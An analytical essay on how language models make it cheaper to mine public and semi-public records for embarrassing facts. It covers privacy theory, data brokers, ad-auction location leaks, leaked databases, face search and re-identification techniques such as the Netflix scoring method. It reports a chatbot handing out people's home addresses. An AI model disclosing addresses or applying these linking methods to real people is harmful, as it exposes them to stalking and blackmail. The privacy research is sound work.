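# Mining public and semi-public data for embarrassing facts about individuals

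## What the risk is and what used to limit it

Mining public and semi-public data for embarrassing facts means searching records that strangers can read or buy, working out which ones concern a particular person, and using them to learn something the person never published. Private detectives, gossip writers and political researchers did this by hand for generations. Software built on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, now does a growing part of the work.

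An invented case shows how separate records can together suggest an embarrassing fact. Anna Weller is deputy head of a secondary school and has two sons. The results page of a 10-kilometre race in a seaside town 300 kilometres from her home lists her name, her age group and a time of 58:14 in March 2019. Her sister's public photo album includes a picture of a family lunch that April, captioned "Seven weeks! So good to have her home." The land register shows that she and her husband sold their house in June. Her biography on the school's website mentions a study sabbatical in spring 2019. On a forum for people with gambling problems, open to anyone with an email address, a user called "tern44" wrote that March about staying at a residential clinic by the sea and being proud to have finished the local 10k in 58:14 on day thirty.

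None of these five pieces of information would trouble the deputy head on its own. But the finishing time ties the forum account to her name, the caption fits the length of a stay in a clinic, the house sale suggests debts, and the biography gives another reason for the same absence. Anyone who has all five will conclude that she spent her sabbatical in treatment for a gambling addiction. They may be wrong, because another runner could also have finished in 58:14 and the forum account could be theirs.

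Four of these traces are public data, which anyone can look up. The forum post is semi-public. Such data isn't published openly, but a stranger can get it by joining a group, searching a leaked database or paying a data broker. Data brokers are companies that collect and sell data about people they have no direct dealings with. "Tern44" is a pseudonymous account, meaning that its holder keeps using the same name, which is not her real one.

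The investigator performed four operations on Weller's data. Collecting is obtaining the five items. Linking is deciding that they concern the same woman, which depended here on a quasi-identifier, a detail (the finishing time) that names nobody but helps to single somebody out. Inferring is concluding from a seaside race and a seven-week absence that she had an addiction. Exposing is telling someone, whether the school governors, a newspaper, or Weller herself in a blackmail letter. These operations don't always occur or fail together. A broker may collect and link records on millions of people without exposing any of them, and a false inference can ruin a person even if every link behind it was correct.

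### Practical obscurity as a matter of cost

For most of her life, Weller was protected because nobody would have bothered to look. To find the race result, someone had to know which race to look up, and the forum held perhaps a hundred thousand posts. Lawyers call this protection practical obscurity, and some American courts have recognised it. The facts are available, but finding and combining them takes so much effort that people leave them alone.

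The protection comes down to a simple inequality. An investigator who acts for gain goes ahead only when

*p* × *G* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that a search turns up something usable, *G* is what the find is worth to the investigator, and *C* is the cost of the search. Suppose that one person in fifty has a secret that a blackmailer could find and sell back for $2,000. The expected gain per person is then $40. A day's work by a human investigator costs $400. Now let that cost fall a hundredfold.

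| | Search costs $400 | Search costs $4 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain per person | $40 | $40 |
| Result per person searched | loss of $360 | profit of $36 |
| Result over 10,000 people | loss of $3.6 million | profit of $360,000 |
| Payment needed to break even, at one secret in fifty | $20,000 | $200 |

At the old price of a search, a sensible blackmailer looks only at rich people or people he already has a tip about, but at the new price he can look at anyone able to pay $200. Each person's risk also changes abruptly. Someone worth $40 to a blackmailer is as safe when a search costs $50 as when it costs $400, but stops being safe when the cost drops to $39. This calculation makes blackmail look somewhat more profitable than it is, because it leaves out the risk of prison and the work of collecting the money, neither of which falls a hundredfold.

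In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) similarly calculate the value of a computer attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of developing it. Criminals could therefore put much effort into one rich target or use one crude method on millions of people, but almost never both, which protected ordinary people from attacks tailored to them. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to remove that protection. They tested this on half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. They sorted the messages by employee, gave each set to a model and asked it to describe everyone the employee was writing to. For one man, it correctly described a wife, with whom he discussed groceries, and a colleague with whom he was having an affair. Processing the whole collection would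 have cost several thousand dollars, or some tens of dollars per mailbox.

That was with the models of early 2025, and prices change quickly. On the easier task of finding passwords in the same emails, Carlini and colleagues found that a small model did better than the original GPT-4 had at launch, at less than a hundredth of the price. For searches of the open web, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, estimate that a profile costs under $3. Such searches also used to require more skill, and Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Privacy*, list the lower barrier to entry among the main new dangers. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, make the strongest claim, that the practical obscurity of pseudonymous users online "no longer holds".

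Gathering information about people had been getting easier for a long time before that. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, pointed out in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age* (1998) that nobody needed to send a person to the courthouse any more to copy the files by hand. Reading all the files and working out what they meant still took a lot of work, and language models make that much easier.

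### Aggregation

Nobody used to put Weller's five traces together because it took too much effort. This does not explain why combining them would wrong her when each was already visible to anyone.

The American legal scholar Daniel Solove attributes the harm to combining facts about a person, which he calls aggregation. Open Rights Group's *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, a summary of his 2006 article, quotes him: "The whole becomes greater than the parts." Combined, scattered facts reveal new ones that the person did not expect anyone to know when she gave up the originals. Solove distinguishes aggregation from identification, which is linking data to a living individual. A marketing database can hold a great deal about a customer without anyone connecting the record to the woman herself, while a guard at a checkpoint knows exactly who she is but little else about her. Weller's trouble starts when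 somebody has the combined facts and also knows whom they describe.

Chen and colleagues give a similar example with more ordinary details. A young researcher posts a screenshot of a conference acceptance email, with the name blacked out, and calls it a first paper. Another post praises the food near campus, and the platform displays the region it came from. The city has only one university. The conference publishes its accepted papers with affiliations and author order, so a reader who combines these details can find the blacked-out name on that list, although no single page identifies the person who posted.

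In *Against Privacy Essentialism* (2026), Solove blames the neglect of this harm on the "secrecy paradigm", the assumption that privacy means hiding things, so a fact once visible to the public can no longer be private. He sorts privacy problems into sixteen kinds under four headings (collection, processing, dissemination and invasion). Aggregation comes under processing, so it can be a problem before anyone has disclosed anything. Two other legal scholars, María Angel and Ryan Calo, object that a list without a definition can include any harm from information that the right people happen to be discussing. Solove replies that strict definitions have done more damage, because courts used them to dismiss real injuries. On aggregation, at least, Solove has the stronger argument. A definition that required a secret would give Weller no grounds for complaint until somebody published the conclusion,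 when complaining would do her little good.

### Contextual integrity

However, Solove's account is incomplete, because the presence of aggregation is not enough to distinguish harmful cases from the many that are harmless or welcome, such as a biographer's work or a doctor's reading of an old file.

Nissenbaum's answer is contextual integrity, which she set out fully in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). Information moves within settings, and each setting has norms about who may pass what to whom. A flow of information is wrong when it breaks the norms of the setting it came from, even if that setting was public. Judging a flow means considering the sender, the recipient, the person the information concerns, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes. Weller told other gamblers about her treatment, under a pseudonym, on the understanding that members support each other.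 If the post reaches the school governors, the subject and type of information are the same, but the recipient and terms have changed completely. The race result is a milder case. The organisers publish times so that runners can compare themselves, and nobody minds a rival looking, but no runner expects someone to use a time to trace a medical history.

Nissenbaum (2007) offers this as a way to judge flows of information, and in particular to explain why some of them cause an outcry, not as a full definition of privacy. Her 1998 paper gives a good example. In 1990 the software company Lotus and the credit bureau Equifax announced a CD-ROM with the names, addresses, estimated incomes and buying habits of some 120 million Americans. They received about 30,000 letters of protest and cancelled the product the following January, while insisting that it violated nobody's privacy. Nobody had settled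 what was wrong with the product, so its cancellation set no rule for other companies, and within a few years others were doing far more.

Few people now openly oppose the theory. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critical paper, found no dissenters among the scientists who discuss it. But the theory is hard to apply. Old settings such as medicine have clear norms, but it is not obvious who sets the norms for a ten-year-old forum whose members have mostly left. Norms also change. If everyone comes to expect employers to search old posts, the searches start to look like a normal part of the setting.

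### The case that public facts are fair game

Many people think these concerns are exaggerated. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the classic argument for this view in 1975, and *Privacy Rights and Public Information* (Rumbold and Wilson, 2018) argues against it. In her example, you own a picture and have a right that others not look at it. If you invite people to look, or carelessly leave it where they can hardly avoid seeing it, you waive that right, and they do you no wrong by looking. The same seems to apply to whatever they infer from the picture. The American judge Richard Posner, whom *Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (Calo, 2011) cites among the sceptics, makes a harsher argument. He argues that people often conceal facts about themselves to mislead those who deal with them, and that the law should protect this no more than it protects fraud in the sale of goods. Weller's case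 fits that description, since the school believed it was granting a study sabbatical.

The practice is also useful. *Epstein Files Engine* (2026) describes a search tool that reporters at The New York Times used on the released files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. They entered a name and got back what the documents contained about that person, who appeared alongside them, and what no newspaper had yet reported. The tool produced more than 60 such profiles in the first weeks. A blanket rule against combining available facts would also forbid this work.

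Rumbold and Wilson argue that people can waive their privacy only intentionally. Information that somebody made public unintentionally stays protected, including anything she did not know others could infer from her posts and would not have wanted known. Their example is an app that Samaritans, a British and Irish suicide-prevention charity, launched in 2014. It monitored the public Twitter posts of people whom a user followed and alerted the user to signs of distress, without telling the people being monitored. The charity said that the data was public, "so user privacy is not an issue". A petition against the app appeared within days, and Samaritans permanently withdrew the app nine days after the launch.

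The reply protects only people who do not know what others can infer, so it will weaken as these methods become better known and fewer people can claim ignorance. Weller has a simpler answer to Thomson. Of her five traces, she published only the forum post, and without her name. The race organisers, her sister, the land registry and the school published the rest, and she can hardly have waived a right through what other people did. Posner's point is harder to answer, but at most it would justify telling the school, which has a stake in the matter, and not the town.

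### Who looks, and for what

A former partner usually wants a new address, news of a new relationship or something to use in a custody dispute, and already knows things that strangers don't, such as a sister's name or an old nickname. A stalker wants to know where someone lives and when they leave the house. Both find this information worth almost any effort, so the inequality offers little protection, and lack of money or skill is what holds them back. Sharma, Kadri and Adler (2025), in *Brokering Safety*, write that abusers can now find what they need through data brokers with "a single search, a few clicks, and a few dollars", and that many victims' best hope of safety is being hard to find. Chatbots can make even the search unnecessary. *Dear Chatbots, Don't Fuel Data Broker-Driven Doxxing*, by the American privacy group EPIC, discusses a case in which the chatbot Grok gave out people's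 home addresses and credited some of them to a data broker.

Blackmailers want a fact that its subject will pay to keep quiet, and they hardly care who the subject is, so they are the most sensitive to the cost of searching. A political opponent wants to get one damaging fact about a particular person into the news before polling day. National campaigns have always paid for such research, so cheap searches will probably affect town council candidates more, since nobody used to think they were worth the fee.

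Employers want a reason to shorten a list of applicants. They may search for everyone on it, and the person who loses the job may never learn why. States look for many things, from tax evasion to dissent. Data mining helps them little against a single important target, since they could always afford investigators for that. It helps them more by letting them look into large numbers of people who were never important.

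### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure the mistakes that all of these actors have to accept. Suppose a tool searches for hidden bankruptcies among the 1,000 members of a professional association, 20 of whom have one that a search could find. The tool names 25 people, 15 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its claims that are correct, is 15 out of 25, or 60%. Its recall, the share of the findable cases that it found, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. If the tool is set to name people only when a match is nearly certain, it might name ten people, nine of them correctly, which would raise its precision to 90% and lower its recall to 45%.

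Low precision does the most harm to the ten people whom the tool wrongly named in the first run, while a blackmailer only wastes a few letters. Carlini and colleagues argue that in computer crime generally, if a tenth of attempts fail because the model produced false information, the attacker's return falls by only a tenth. An employer who rejects a sound applicant over somebody else's bankruptcy may never notice the mistake. A newspaper has a strong reason to care about precision because it can be sued for libel.

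Precision also varies with the task, even for the same kind of software. In the Enron emails, a conventional scanning tool found a little over 300 passwords at just under 70% precision, while a language model found more than 600 at over 95%. When Carlini and colleagues had a model look for sensitive financial documents among a million images from the web, only 12 of the 210 it flagged were real, a precision of about 6%. Recall is harder to measure because it requires already knowing everything there was to find, which researchers can arrange in a test but not for a real person.

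## Where the data comes from

Someone investigating a real Anna Weller would have far more than five traces. Some would be free, others would require a subscription or contract, and a few would be stolen. Some would also last much longer than others, which matters to anyone hoping an old mistake will be forgotten.

### Government records

Governments publish facts about individuals for good reasons. Buyers need to know who owns a house, suppliers need to know who runs a company, and the public can't check on judges who work in secret. Rules and fees differ from place to place, so the table gives one typical example of each kind of record.

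| Record | What it contains | Who can get it, and the price | How long it lasts | What it can give away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal bankruptcy file | Debts, creditors, income, property | Anyone with an account, at 10 cents a page | Usually decades | Gambling debts, medical bills |
| Land register, England and Wales | Owner, mortgage lender, often the price paid | Anyone, for a few pounds | Permanently | A hurried sale, a separation |
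| US state voter file | Name, address, often party and which elections the person voted in | Campaigns, and in some states anyone, from nothing to thousands of dollars for a whole state | Buyers keep old copies | Political leaning, the address of someone in hiding |
| UK company register | Directors, month and year of birth, accounts | Anyone, free | Years after the company closes | A failed business, an undeclared second job |

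Court files usually reveal the most, because people in a legal dispute have to set out things they would not otherwise write down. A divorce petition may describe an affair or a drinking problem. It is one side's account, and the accusation stays in the file even if the judge did not believe it. Many American courts let anyone read such files, while English family courts mostly close theirs to outsiders.

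Records stay available for longer than people expect. American credit bureaus must drop a bankruptcy from their reports after ten years, but the court keeps its file, and anyone who copied the file can keep the copy.

### Data brokers and people-search sites

Many of those copies belong to people-search sites, data brokers that sell to the general public. *A Close Up Look at the Consumer Data Broker Radaris* (Krebs, 2024) describes a large American network of them. A Radaris report typically draws on public and court documents, and includes a person's current and old addresses, phone numbers, email addresses and registered website names. It also lists addresses and phone numbers for relatives and associates. This is serious for someone who has moved to get away from a former partner, because her parents may still live where they always did. One of the network's sites charged $34.99 a month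 to see the results.

These sites often resell each other's reports. When Krebs looked, the reports advertised on Radaris came from another company, TruthFinder, and Radaris also ran several other people-search sites. The Better Business Bureau, which collects consumer complaints, gave Radaris an F for consistently ignoring people who wanted their information removed.

Other brokers sell to companies, and their files contain more guesswork. For The Markup's *Who's buying your personal data* (2026), reporters examined files from Acxiom, a very large broker in Arkansas. Volunteers recruited by the campaign group Consumer Reports had used new state privacy laws to obtain them. One woman in Oregon received 58 pages on her supposed income, jobs, education, shopping and charitable giving, with the coordinates of places where Acxiom thought she had lived. Across the files, Acxiom made predictions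 in more than 3,000 categories. Many were trivial, such as the chance of buying a particular car, but Acxiom also estimated how much people drank, how heavy they were for their height, whether they were short of food and whether they could pay their medical bills.

The files named more than 100 companies that had bought data, including State Farm, JPMorgan Chase and Janssen Pharmaceuticals. CalMatters' *Data brokers have detailed files on you. Here’s what’s in them* (2026) adds that the reports volunteers received from large brokers typically contained Social Security numbers.

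Much of the Oregon woman's file was wrong. The errors matter little to an advertiser, but they matter a good deal to her if an insurer treats a guess about her drinking as fact. For now, a jealous neighbour would find a people-search site more useful than Acxiom, whose customers are businesses.

Brokers also buy data from one another. According to the Federal Register's *Mobilewalla, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), the Georgia broker Mobilewalla collects nothing directly from the people in its files. It has bought their locations and phone numbers from other brokers and collected more through advertising auctions. Someone who traces a mistake to one broker may therefore have to correct it at several others whose names she doesn't know.

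### From the phone to the broker

A phone's location can reveal more than anything its owner would write. Scaturro and Zenda (2026), in *Your Phone Knows You’re at the Doctor, and Data Brokers Do, Too*, note that the American health privacy law, HIPAA, doesn't cover the location data a phone gives off in a hospital, an abortion clinic or a meeting of Alcoholics Anonymous. A San Diego leukaemia patient they interviewed kept seeing advertisements for juice cleanses and Mexican cancer clinics during hospital visits, and blames location tracking. That may well be right, but web searches about leukaemia could have triggered the same advertisements.

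The usual route from a phone to a buyer has five steps:

1. The owner lets an app see where the phone is, for instance to get a local weather forecast.
2. The app contains a software development kit (SDK), which is ready-made code from another company. An advertising SDK fills the app's advertising space. Android has no separate location permission for SDKs, so this one gets the same access as the app.
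3. When a space comes free, the SDK sends an advertising exchange a bid request. This can include the phone's location and its advertising identifier, a code by which advertisers recognise the same phone again.
4. The exchange passes the request to possible bidders, sometimes thousands of them, and they bid within a fraction of a second.
5. The winner shows its advertisement, but the losers have received the data too. A broker among them can store it, add it to earlier records with the same identifier and sell the phone's history.

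Some apps skip the auction and sell locations straight to a broker.

The American digital rights group EFF examined the second and third steps in August 2026. It read the public instructions for dozens of advertising SDKs and singled out four that collect location by default once an app has permission. One of them, InMobi, tells developers that requests with a location typically earn more. EFF then recorded the traffic from two Android apps, a QR code scanner with more than 50 million downloads and a speedometer with more than 10 million. Both sent precise coordinates to BidMachine, an advertising company that had said in its published guidance that it did not collect them. Neither app asked for consent to this. BidMachine corrected the guidance after EFF got in touch, but kept location collection on by default.

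EFF chose these four because their defaults were especially bad, so the result is not an industry-wide rate. A third company, Verve, replied that it blurs locations before using them, and EFF confirmed from Verve's published code that it rounds the coordinates. With precise permission, an app gets a position within about 160 feet, and sometimes within 10. A buyer can tell a clinic from the bakery next door with 10-foot accuracy, but often not with 160-foot accuracy.

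The last step depends on bidders keeping data that they were supposed to use only for bidding. In its *Mobilewalla Complaint*, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator, alleges that the data broker Mobilewalla relied mainly on auction data for its products and kept the contents of bid requests even when it lost. Between January 2018 and June 2020, it allegedly collected more than 500 million advertising identifiers together with precise locations (FTC, 2024). The exchanges' rules prohibited this, but FTC staff noted that few if any technical controls stop a bidder from keeping what it receives. A final FTC order now bars Mobilewalla, but no other company, from collecting auction data for any purpose other than bidding.

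Advertisers, retailers and government agencies, including the FBI and military intelligence, buy phone location histories, according to CybersecAsia's *Android ad SDKs leak precise location data without user awareness*. The records carry a code instead of a name, but a few regular stops are often enough to identify the phone's owner. The owner can reset the code, but this doesn't affect histories that brokers have already sold.

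### Leaked databases

In 2025 hackers broke into Gravy Analytics, another location broker, and the stolen files pointed to thousands of apps as possible sources of its data. According to EFF, many of the apps' developers told journalists that they had never dealt with the company, or even heard of it. That may be true, because an SDK can send data to an auction without the developer's knowledge.

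A breach can expose almost any private record, from medical notes to messages, but even a list of logins can embarrass people. In late 2025 the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found an unprotected database of 149,404,754 logins and passwords, as GB News' *Change your password NOW! 149 million online accounts leak* reports. Some were for OnlyFans, a subscription site known mainly for sexual content. Others were for dating sites, according to ExpressVPN, which published Fowler's findings. A dating site wouldn't tell an employer whether a married employee has an account, but anyone with a leaked list can look up the employee's email address.

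A person's email address in a leaked user list is weaker evidence than it seems, because some sites don't check that an address belongs to the person signing up. The lists also stay useful indefinitely, because a user can change a leaked password but not the fact that she had an account. Criminals sell new lists and often give old ones away. Possessing or using stolen data can be a crime, which probably deters newspapers and large employers much more than it deters blackmailers.

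### Posts and the copies that outlast them

Social media posts are free to read and require at most a friend request. They can contain opinions, jokes, photographs, friends' names, and the time and place of an evening out. Often, a post becomes embarrassing only later, for example when the student who wrote it has become a teacher or is standing for the council.

Embarrassing web pages can remain available after they are deleted, because other people's software constantly copies the web. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit, saves old versions of pages in its Wayback Machine, where anyone can look them up. Common Crawl, another nonprofit, copies pages from across the web and publishes the copies for free, and AI developers use them to build training data.

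Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, measured how much personal material one such collection contains. Researchers released the collection, DataComp CommonPool, in 2023 for training image models. It lists the web addresses and captions of 12.8 billion images, drawn from Common Crawl's copies of the web between 2014 and 2022, and comes with a program that downloads the images. Its makers warned that it very probably contained sensitive data, and they set the program to blur faces. People have downloaded CommonPool and its related datasets more than two million times.

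In April 2025 Hong and colleagues took a random sample of 12.8 million entries, a thousandth of the full collection. This was too many images to inspect by eye, so they used software to read the text in them and flag anything that looked like personal information. The software made many mistakes, such as taking random digits for account numbers, so they checked the flagged images by eye before counting any. They found credit cards with names and security codes, driving licences, Social Security numbers, passports from several countries, and birth certificates, most of which belonged to celebrities. They didn't publish a count of these documents, so readers can't use the sample to estimate how many are in the full collection.

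Hong and colleagues searched a sample of one thousandth of the collection for CVs and cover letters, using keywords. They found 3,770 possible examples, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. Of these, 805 were legible and not obviously fake. They then looked for each applicant online and accepted a match only if a public profile or news story agreed with the document on at least three details, such as job title, city and year of graduation. This left 168 documents, so the whole collection should contain about 168,000, and they give a range of 136,000 to 200,000.

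The range covers chance error in the sampling. The true number of such documents is probably higher, because the search terms were in English and applicants without a public profile were excluded. However, the count is of images, and some CVs appeared on more than one site, so some people may be counted more than once. Besides work history, some CVs gave the applicant's religion, disability, marital status or criminal record, which the applicant had meant for one employer.

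The blurring also failed on a large scale. Hong and colleagues estimate from a further check of 100,000 images that the face detector missed human faces in 100 to 119 million CommonPool pictures. Most of these faces are too small to recognise easily. Cameras can also add hidden data to pictures, and in a sample of pictures with location tags, 28.6% gave precise coordinates.

### Why deleting the original often fails

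Every picture in CommonPool was online when the dataset was built in 2023, but the same audit found that 21.4% of the sampled links no longer worked two years later. Someone who starts looking now will therefore find many of the pictures gone. The captions remain in the list, though, and anyone who downloaded the pictures in 2023 may still have them. Hong and colleagues also checked a random thousand of the dead links and found that the Wayback Machine had a record of about a fifth of them. Deleting an image protects against a casual search, but not against a person or company with an older copy.

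Reposting also makes personal data harder to remove. Hong and colleagues traced a picture of a military document containing a Social Security number to a social media account with the same name as the person in the document. CommonPool had collected the picture from an image-hosting site, so taking down the social media post would not have kept it out of CommonPool. More than half of the 168 CVs came from the image servers of Bing and Pinterest, which display pictures from all over the web.

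It can also be unclear whom to ask for removal. When someone found their own medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier collection of the same kind, one of its makers replied that the website hosting the pictures was responsible, because LAION itself hosted none. LAION-5B is indeed only a list of links, but this left the patient to find every site that had a copy and persuade it to remove the records, while other people kept using the list to download them. Opt-out tools, covered in a later section, have a similar weakness because people must first discover that they are in the data.

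### What other people publish

Weller could have deleted her forum post, but not her sister's album. Hong and colleagues distinguish the person whom data describes from the person who uploads it, and in many of their examples these are different people. Applicants had put their referees' phone numbers, their father's name and their children's dates of birth in their CVs. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with a caption giving the child's full name and illness. A parent may well have agreed to this for a news story or a family blog, but the child will have to live with it as an adult.

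Employers publish information about people on staff pages and in press releases, and clubs publish results and team photographs. The person concerned can complain, and sometimes the publisher agrees to remove the material. But each publisher usually has a legitimate reason for publishing it, and none of them can see what the others have published.

People can only object to material they know about, and most people appear in the background of photos taken by strangers. Those photos used to be safe because they had no names attached, but face search removes that protection. Malwarebytes' *9 million images of people’s faces exposed by reverse lookup service* explains that ordinary image search looks for the same picture or a similar one, while face recognition derives features from a face and compares them with an index of other faces, so it can find the same person in different clothes, in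 a different place and years apart.

PimEyes, a service that began in Poland, lets anyone search for a person by their face. It cost $29.99 a month when The New York Times tested it on a dozen of its journalists for *A face search engine anyone can use is alarmingly accurate* (2022). *Face Recognition for the Masses* put its index at more than 900 million faces and noted that its results included pictures from Instagram and YouTube, although PimEyes said that it did not collect from social media. Michigan Public (2023) describes it finding people in the background of photographs taken at restaurants and concerts, which they had never known about. Such a picture can show someone at a protest, or in a bar with a person they have denied knowing.

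Clearview AI has scraped more than 30 billion images, by its own count, from social media and other websites. It sells searches mainly to police forces, so a private blackmailer can't simply subscribe. European regulators have fined it for breaking data protection law, but closing an account doesn't remove the photographs Clearview has already copied from it.

These services also create new collections that can leak. ClarityCheck, a people-search site, offers to "identify anyone in a photo", according to Ars Technica's *Reverse-lookup service exposed millions of photos of people’s faces* (2026), although the site denies in a disclaimer that it provides face recognition. In August 2026 Fowler reported that about 9 million image files linked to the site, totaling 450 gigabytes, had been open to anyone with the web address. Many were in folders called "faces" and "profiles", and the images included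 children. The Next Web's *A “private and secure” face-search tool left 9 million photos exposed* describes a separate flaw that let visitors enter a name and get possible email addresses, phone numbers and home addresses.

ClarityCheck closed the data store after Fowler reported it. The company disputed that the files had been public, arguing that search engines didn't list the address. This is a poor defence, since the address was in the code of ClarityCheck's website and the files had no password. Its better objection is that the files included duplicates and cropped copies, as Adlam reports in *ClarityCheck Left 9 Million Face-Image Files Exposed*, so they show fewer than 9 million people. There is also no evidence that criminals took the files, though Fowler had no access logs to check.

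In its terms, ClarityCheck promised to delete uploaded images after 14 days, but Information Security Buzz reports that Fowler found older ones. Many of the people pictured had probably never used the site. Someone else had uploaded their photos to identify them, in some cases apparently using pictures from a dating profile, so they had no account to close and no reason to contact the company.

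## Linking scattered records to one person

One finishing time was enough to link Anna Weller's forum account to her name. More often, an investigator combines several ordinary details, each of which fits thousands of people, until only one person fits them all.

Suppose an anonymous post reveals its writer's home town, occupation and year of birth. One American in 3,000 lives in that town, one in 500 does that job, and one in 80 has that birth year.

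| What the investigator knows | Share of people who fit | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the United States | | 340,000,000 |
| Town | 1 in 3,000 | about 113,000 |
| Occupation | 1 in 500 | about 227 |
| Year of birth | 1 in 80 | about 3 |

Anyone could look up three people in an afternoon, and a fourth detail shared by one person in ten would usually rule out everyone but the writer.

This multiplication assumes that the details are independent, so that the job is equally common in every town and every birth year. Even the simple example breaks that assumption. Working people come from about 45 birth years, not 80, so five people fit the description instead of three. The error can be much larger. If the writer is a university lecturer in a university town, perhaps one resident in 20 does the same job, and about 125 people fit.

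An ordinary detail can help identify someone if it is rare where they live. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) gives the example of a Chicago ZIP code that consisted mainly of a retirement community. Fewer than 12 residents were under 65, so a birth date in 1954, though common nationally, was nearly enough to identify someone there.

### Birth dates and postcodes

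Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist, was studying hospital records, which most American states collected. Many states shared copies without patients' names, but these often kept each patient's ZIP code, birth date and gender. For $20, Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, which had the same three details next to each voter's name and address. Anyone with both files could look for patients and voters who matched on all three.

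Records are easier to link to one person when fewer people share the same combination of details. Sweeney estimated from the 1990 census that the combination of ZIP code, gender and full date of birth was probably unique for 87% of Americans, or 216 million out of 248 million. The figure fell to 53% with town in place of ZIP code, and to 18% with county.

The 87% became famous, but it is probably too high. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. He took the number of people of each age and gender in every ZIP code area and assumed that births fall evenly over the year. If *n* people in an area share a gender and birth year, the chance that one of them has a birthday to herself is

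(364/365)<sup>*n*−1</sup>

For a typical American under 50, *n* was about 200, which gives a 58% chance of being unique. For a 19-year-old woman in College Station, a Texas university town, *n* was more than 3,700, and the chance is practically zero. Golle couldn't fully explain the gap between his figure and Sweeney's, but he suspected it came from the 1990 data, which gave ages by ZIP code only in five-year bands. A rougher calculation on the blog of the mathematician John D. Cook supports Golle's figure. There are 56,940 combinations of gender and birth date over a 78-year life, and if a ZIP code's 25,000 residents are spread evenly over them, about 64% are unique.

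Identifying people this way depends almost entirely on knowing their exact day of birth. Golle found that 4.2% of people were unique when only the month and year of birth were known, and 0.2% when only the year was known. A friend's public birthday greeting is therefore much more useful for identifying someone than the age on a race result.

### The Netflix attack

Birth date and ZIP code are quasi-identifiers that a careful publisher can list in advance and make less precise. Records of what people watch, buy or read are harder to protect because there are thousands of possible entries and each person has a different small set of them.

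In 2006 the film rental company Netflix published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without names, as the material for a $1 million contest to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed how someone who knew a few films that a subscriber had rated could find the rest. Their method gives every record in the data a score:

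*score* = sum over the known films of (1 / log *n*) × (closeness of rating + closeness of date)

Here *n* is the number of subscribers who rated the film. The weight 1 / log *n* makes rarely rated films count for more, since many more people have seen the popular ones. A film with 100 ratings counts two and a half times as much as one with 100,000.

Some record always scores highest, even if the person isn't in the data, so Narayanan and Shmatikov added a second rule. The best score must beat the runner-up by more than 1.5 times the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary. If the standard deviation is 2 points and the best record scores 14, the runner-up must score below 11. Otherwise the method gives no answer. They tested the rule by deleting the target's record and searching again, and the method usually found no match. The rule mattered because Netflix had released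 the ratings of only about an eighth of its subscribers.

Narayanan and Shmatikov could single out 99% of the records in Netflix's published data using eight ratings, two of them possibly wrong, and dates off by up to 14 days. For 68% of the records, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough. Netflix had said that it altered the data to protect people, but when the researchers compared two acquaintances' real histories with the published versions, they found that at most 1 of 306 ratings had been changed for one and 5 of 229 for the other.

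An attacker might learn a few of a colleague's film ratings in conversation, but Narayanan and Shmatikov took theirs from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people review films publicly, often under their own names. Because of the site's rules on copying, they tried only a few dozen users, and matched two of them to Netflix histories. Both matches were very strong, at 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next-best candidate, while the gap for nearly everyone else in the sample was 2 or less. One of the matched histories contained strong opinions on political and religious films that the person had not reviewed on IMDb. Narayanan and Shmatikov called this a proof of concept, and it can't be used to estimate what share of IMDb users they could have found.

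### Four places and times

People's movements are at least as distinctive as their taste in films. In a 2013 study cited in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four points, each an approximate place and time, singled out 95% of 1.5 million mobile phone users. Weller's race and the family lunch would supply two of those points.

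Adding people to a location dataset only slightly reduces the share who can be singled out. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) found that three location points were enough to single out 98% of people in a dataset of 100,000 and 93% in a dataset of a million. The percentage varies between places. In Shenzhen, China, four points singled out nearly 75% of people, and further points raised this only to about 80%, according to *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*.

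### Being unique is not the same as being named

These percentages measure the share of records that are unique. A unique record stays anonymous until someone finds the same details next to a name, so critics think such demonstrations exaggerate the danger. The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* accepts that Sweeney's work is important, but not that it is "an indictment of de-identification" (stripping names from data before release). Her best-known success was finding the medical records of a governor of Massachusetts, a public figure rather than a typical patient.

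*Re-identification of individuals in genomic datasets using public face images* offers experimental support for the critics. The researchers tried to match photographs of faces to anonymous genomes and concluded that the average risk was low in practice. They had fairly low success even when they used people's true physical traits instead of guessing them from the photographs.

However, the Future of Privacy Forum was responding to a newer study by Sweeney of people who were not famous. The Personal Genome Project publishes volunteers' DNA and health details, and Schneier (2013), in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, reports that about 579 of the 1,130 volunteers Sweeney reviewed had given their ZIP code, birth date and gender. Using voter lists and other public records, she named 241 of them, or 42%. The project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, counting nicknames. The critics are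 right that fewer people can be named than have a unique combination of these details, but 42% is still a large share.

Narayanan and Shmatikov had already argued in 2008 that a release does harm if it exposes anyone at all, whether or not the average subscriber minds. The damage also lasts. If someone links a film history to a woman's name and she later opens an account under a new pseudonym, discussing the same films there could lead people back to her.

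The critics' best point was that these attacks took effort, since they needed two datasets with matching columns. Language models can now compare ordinary sentences, which contain most of what people reveal online.

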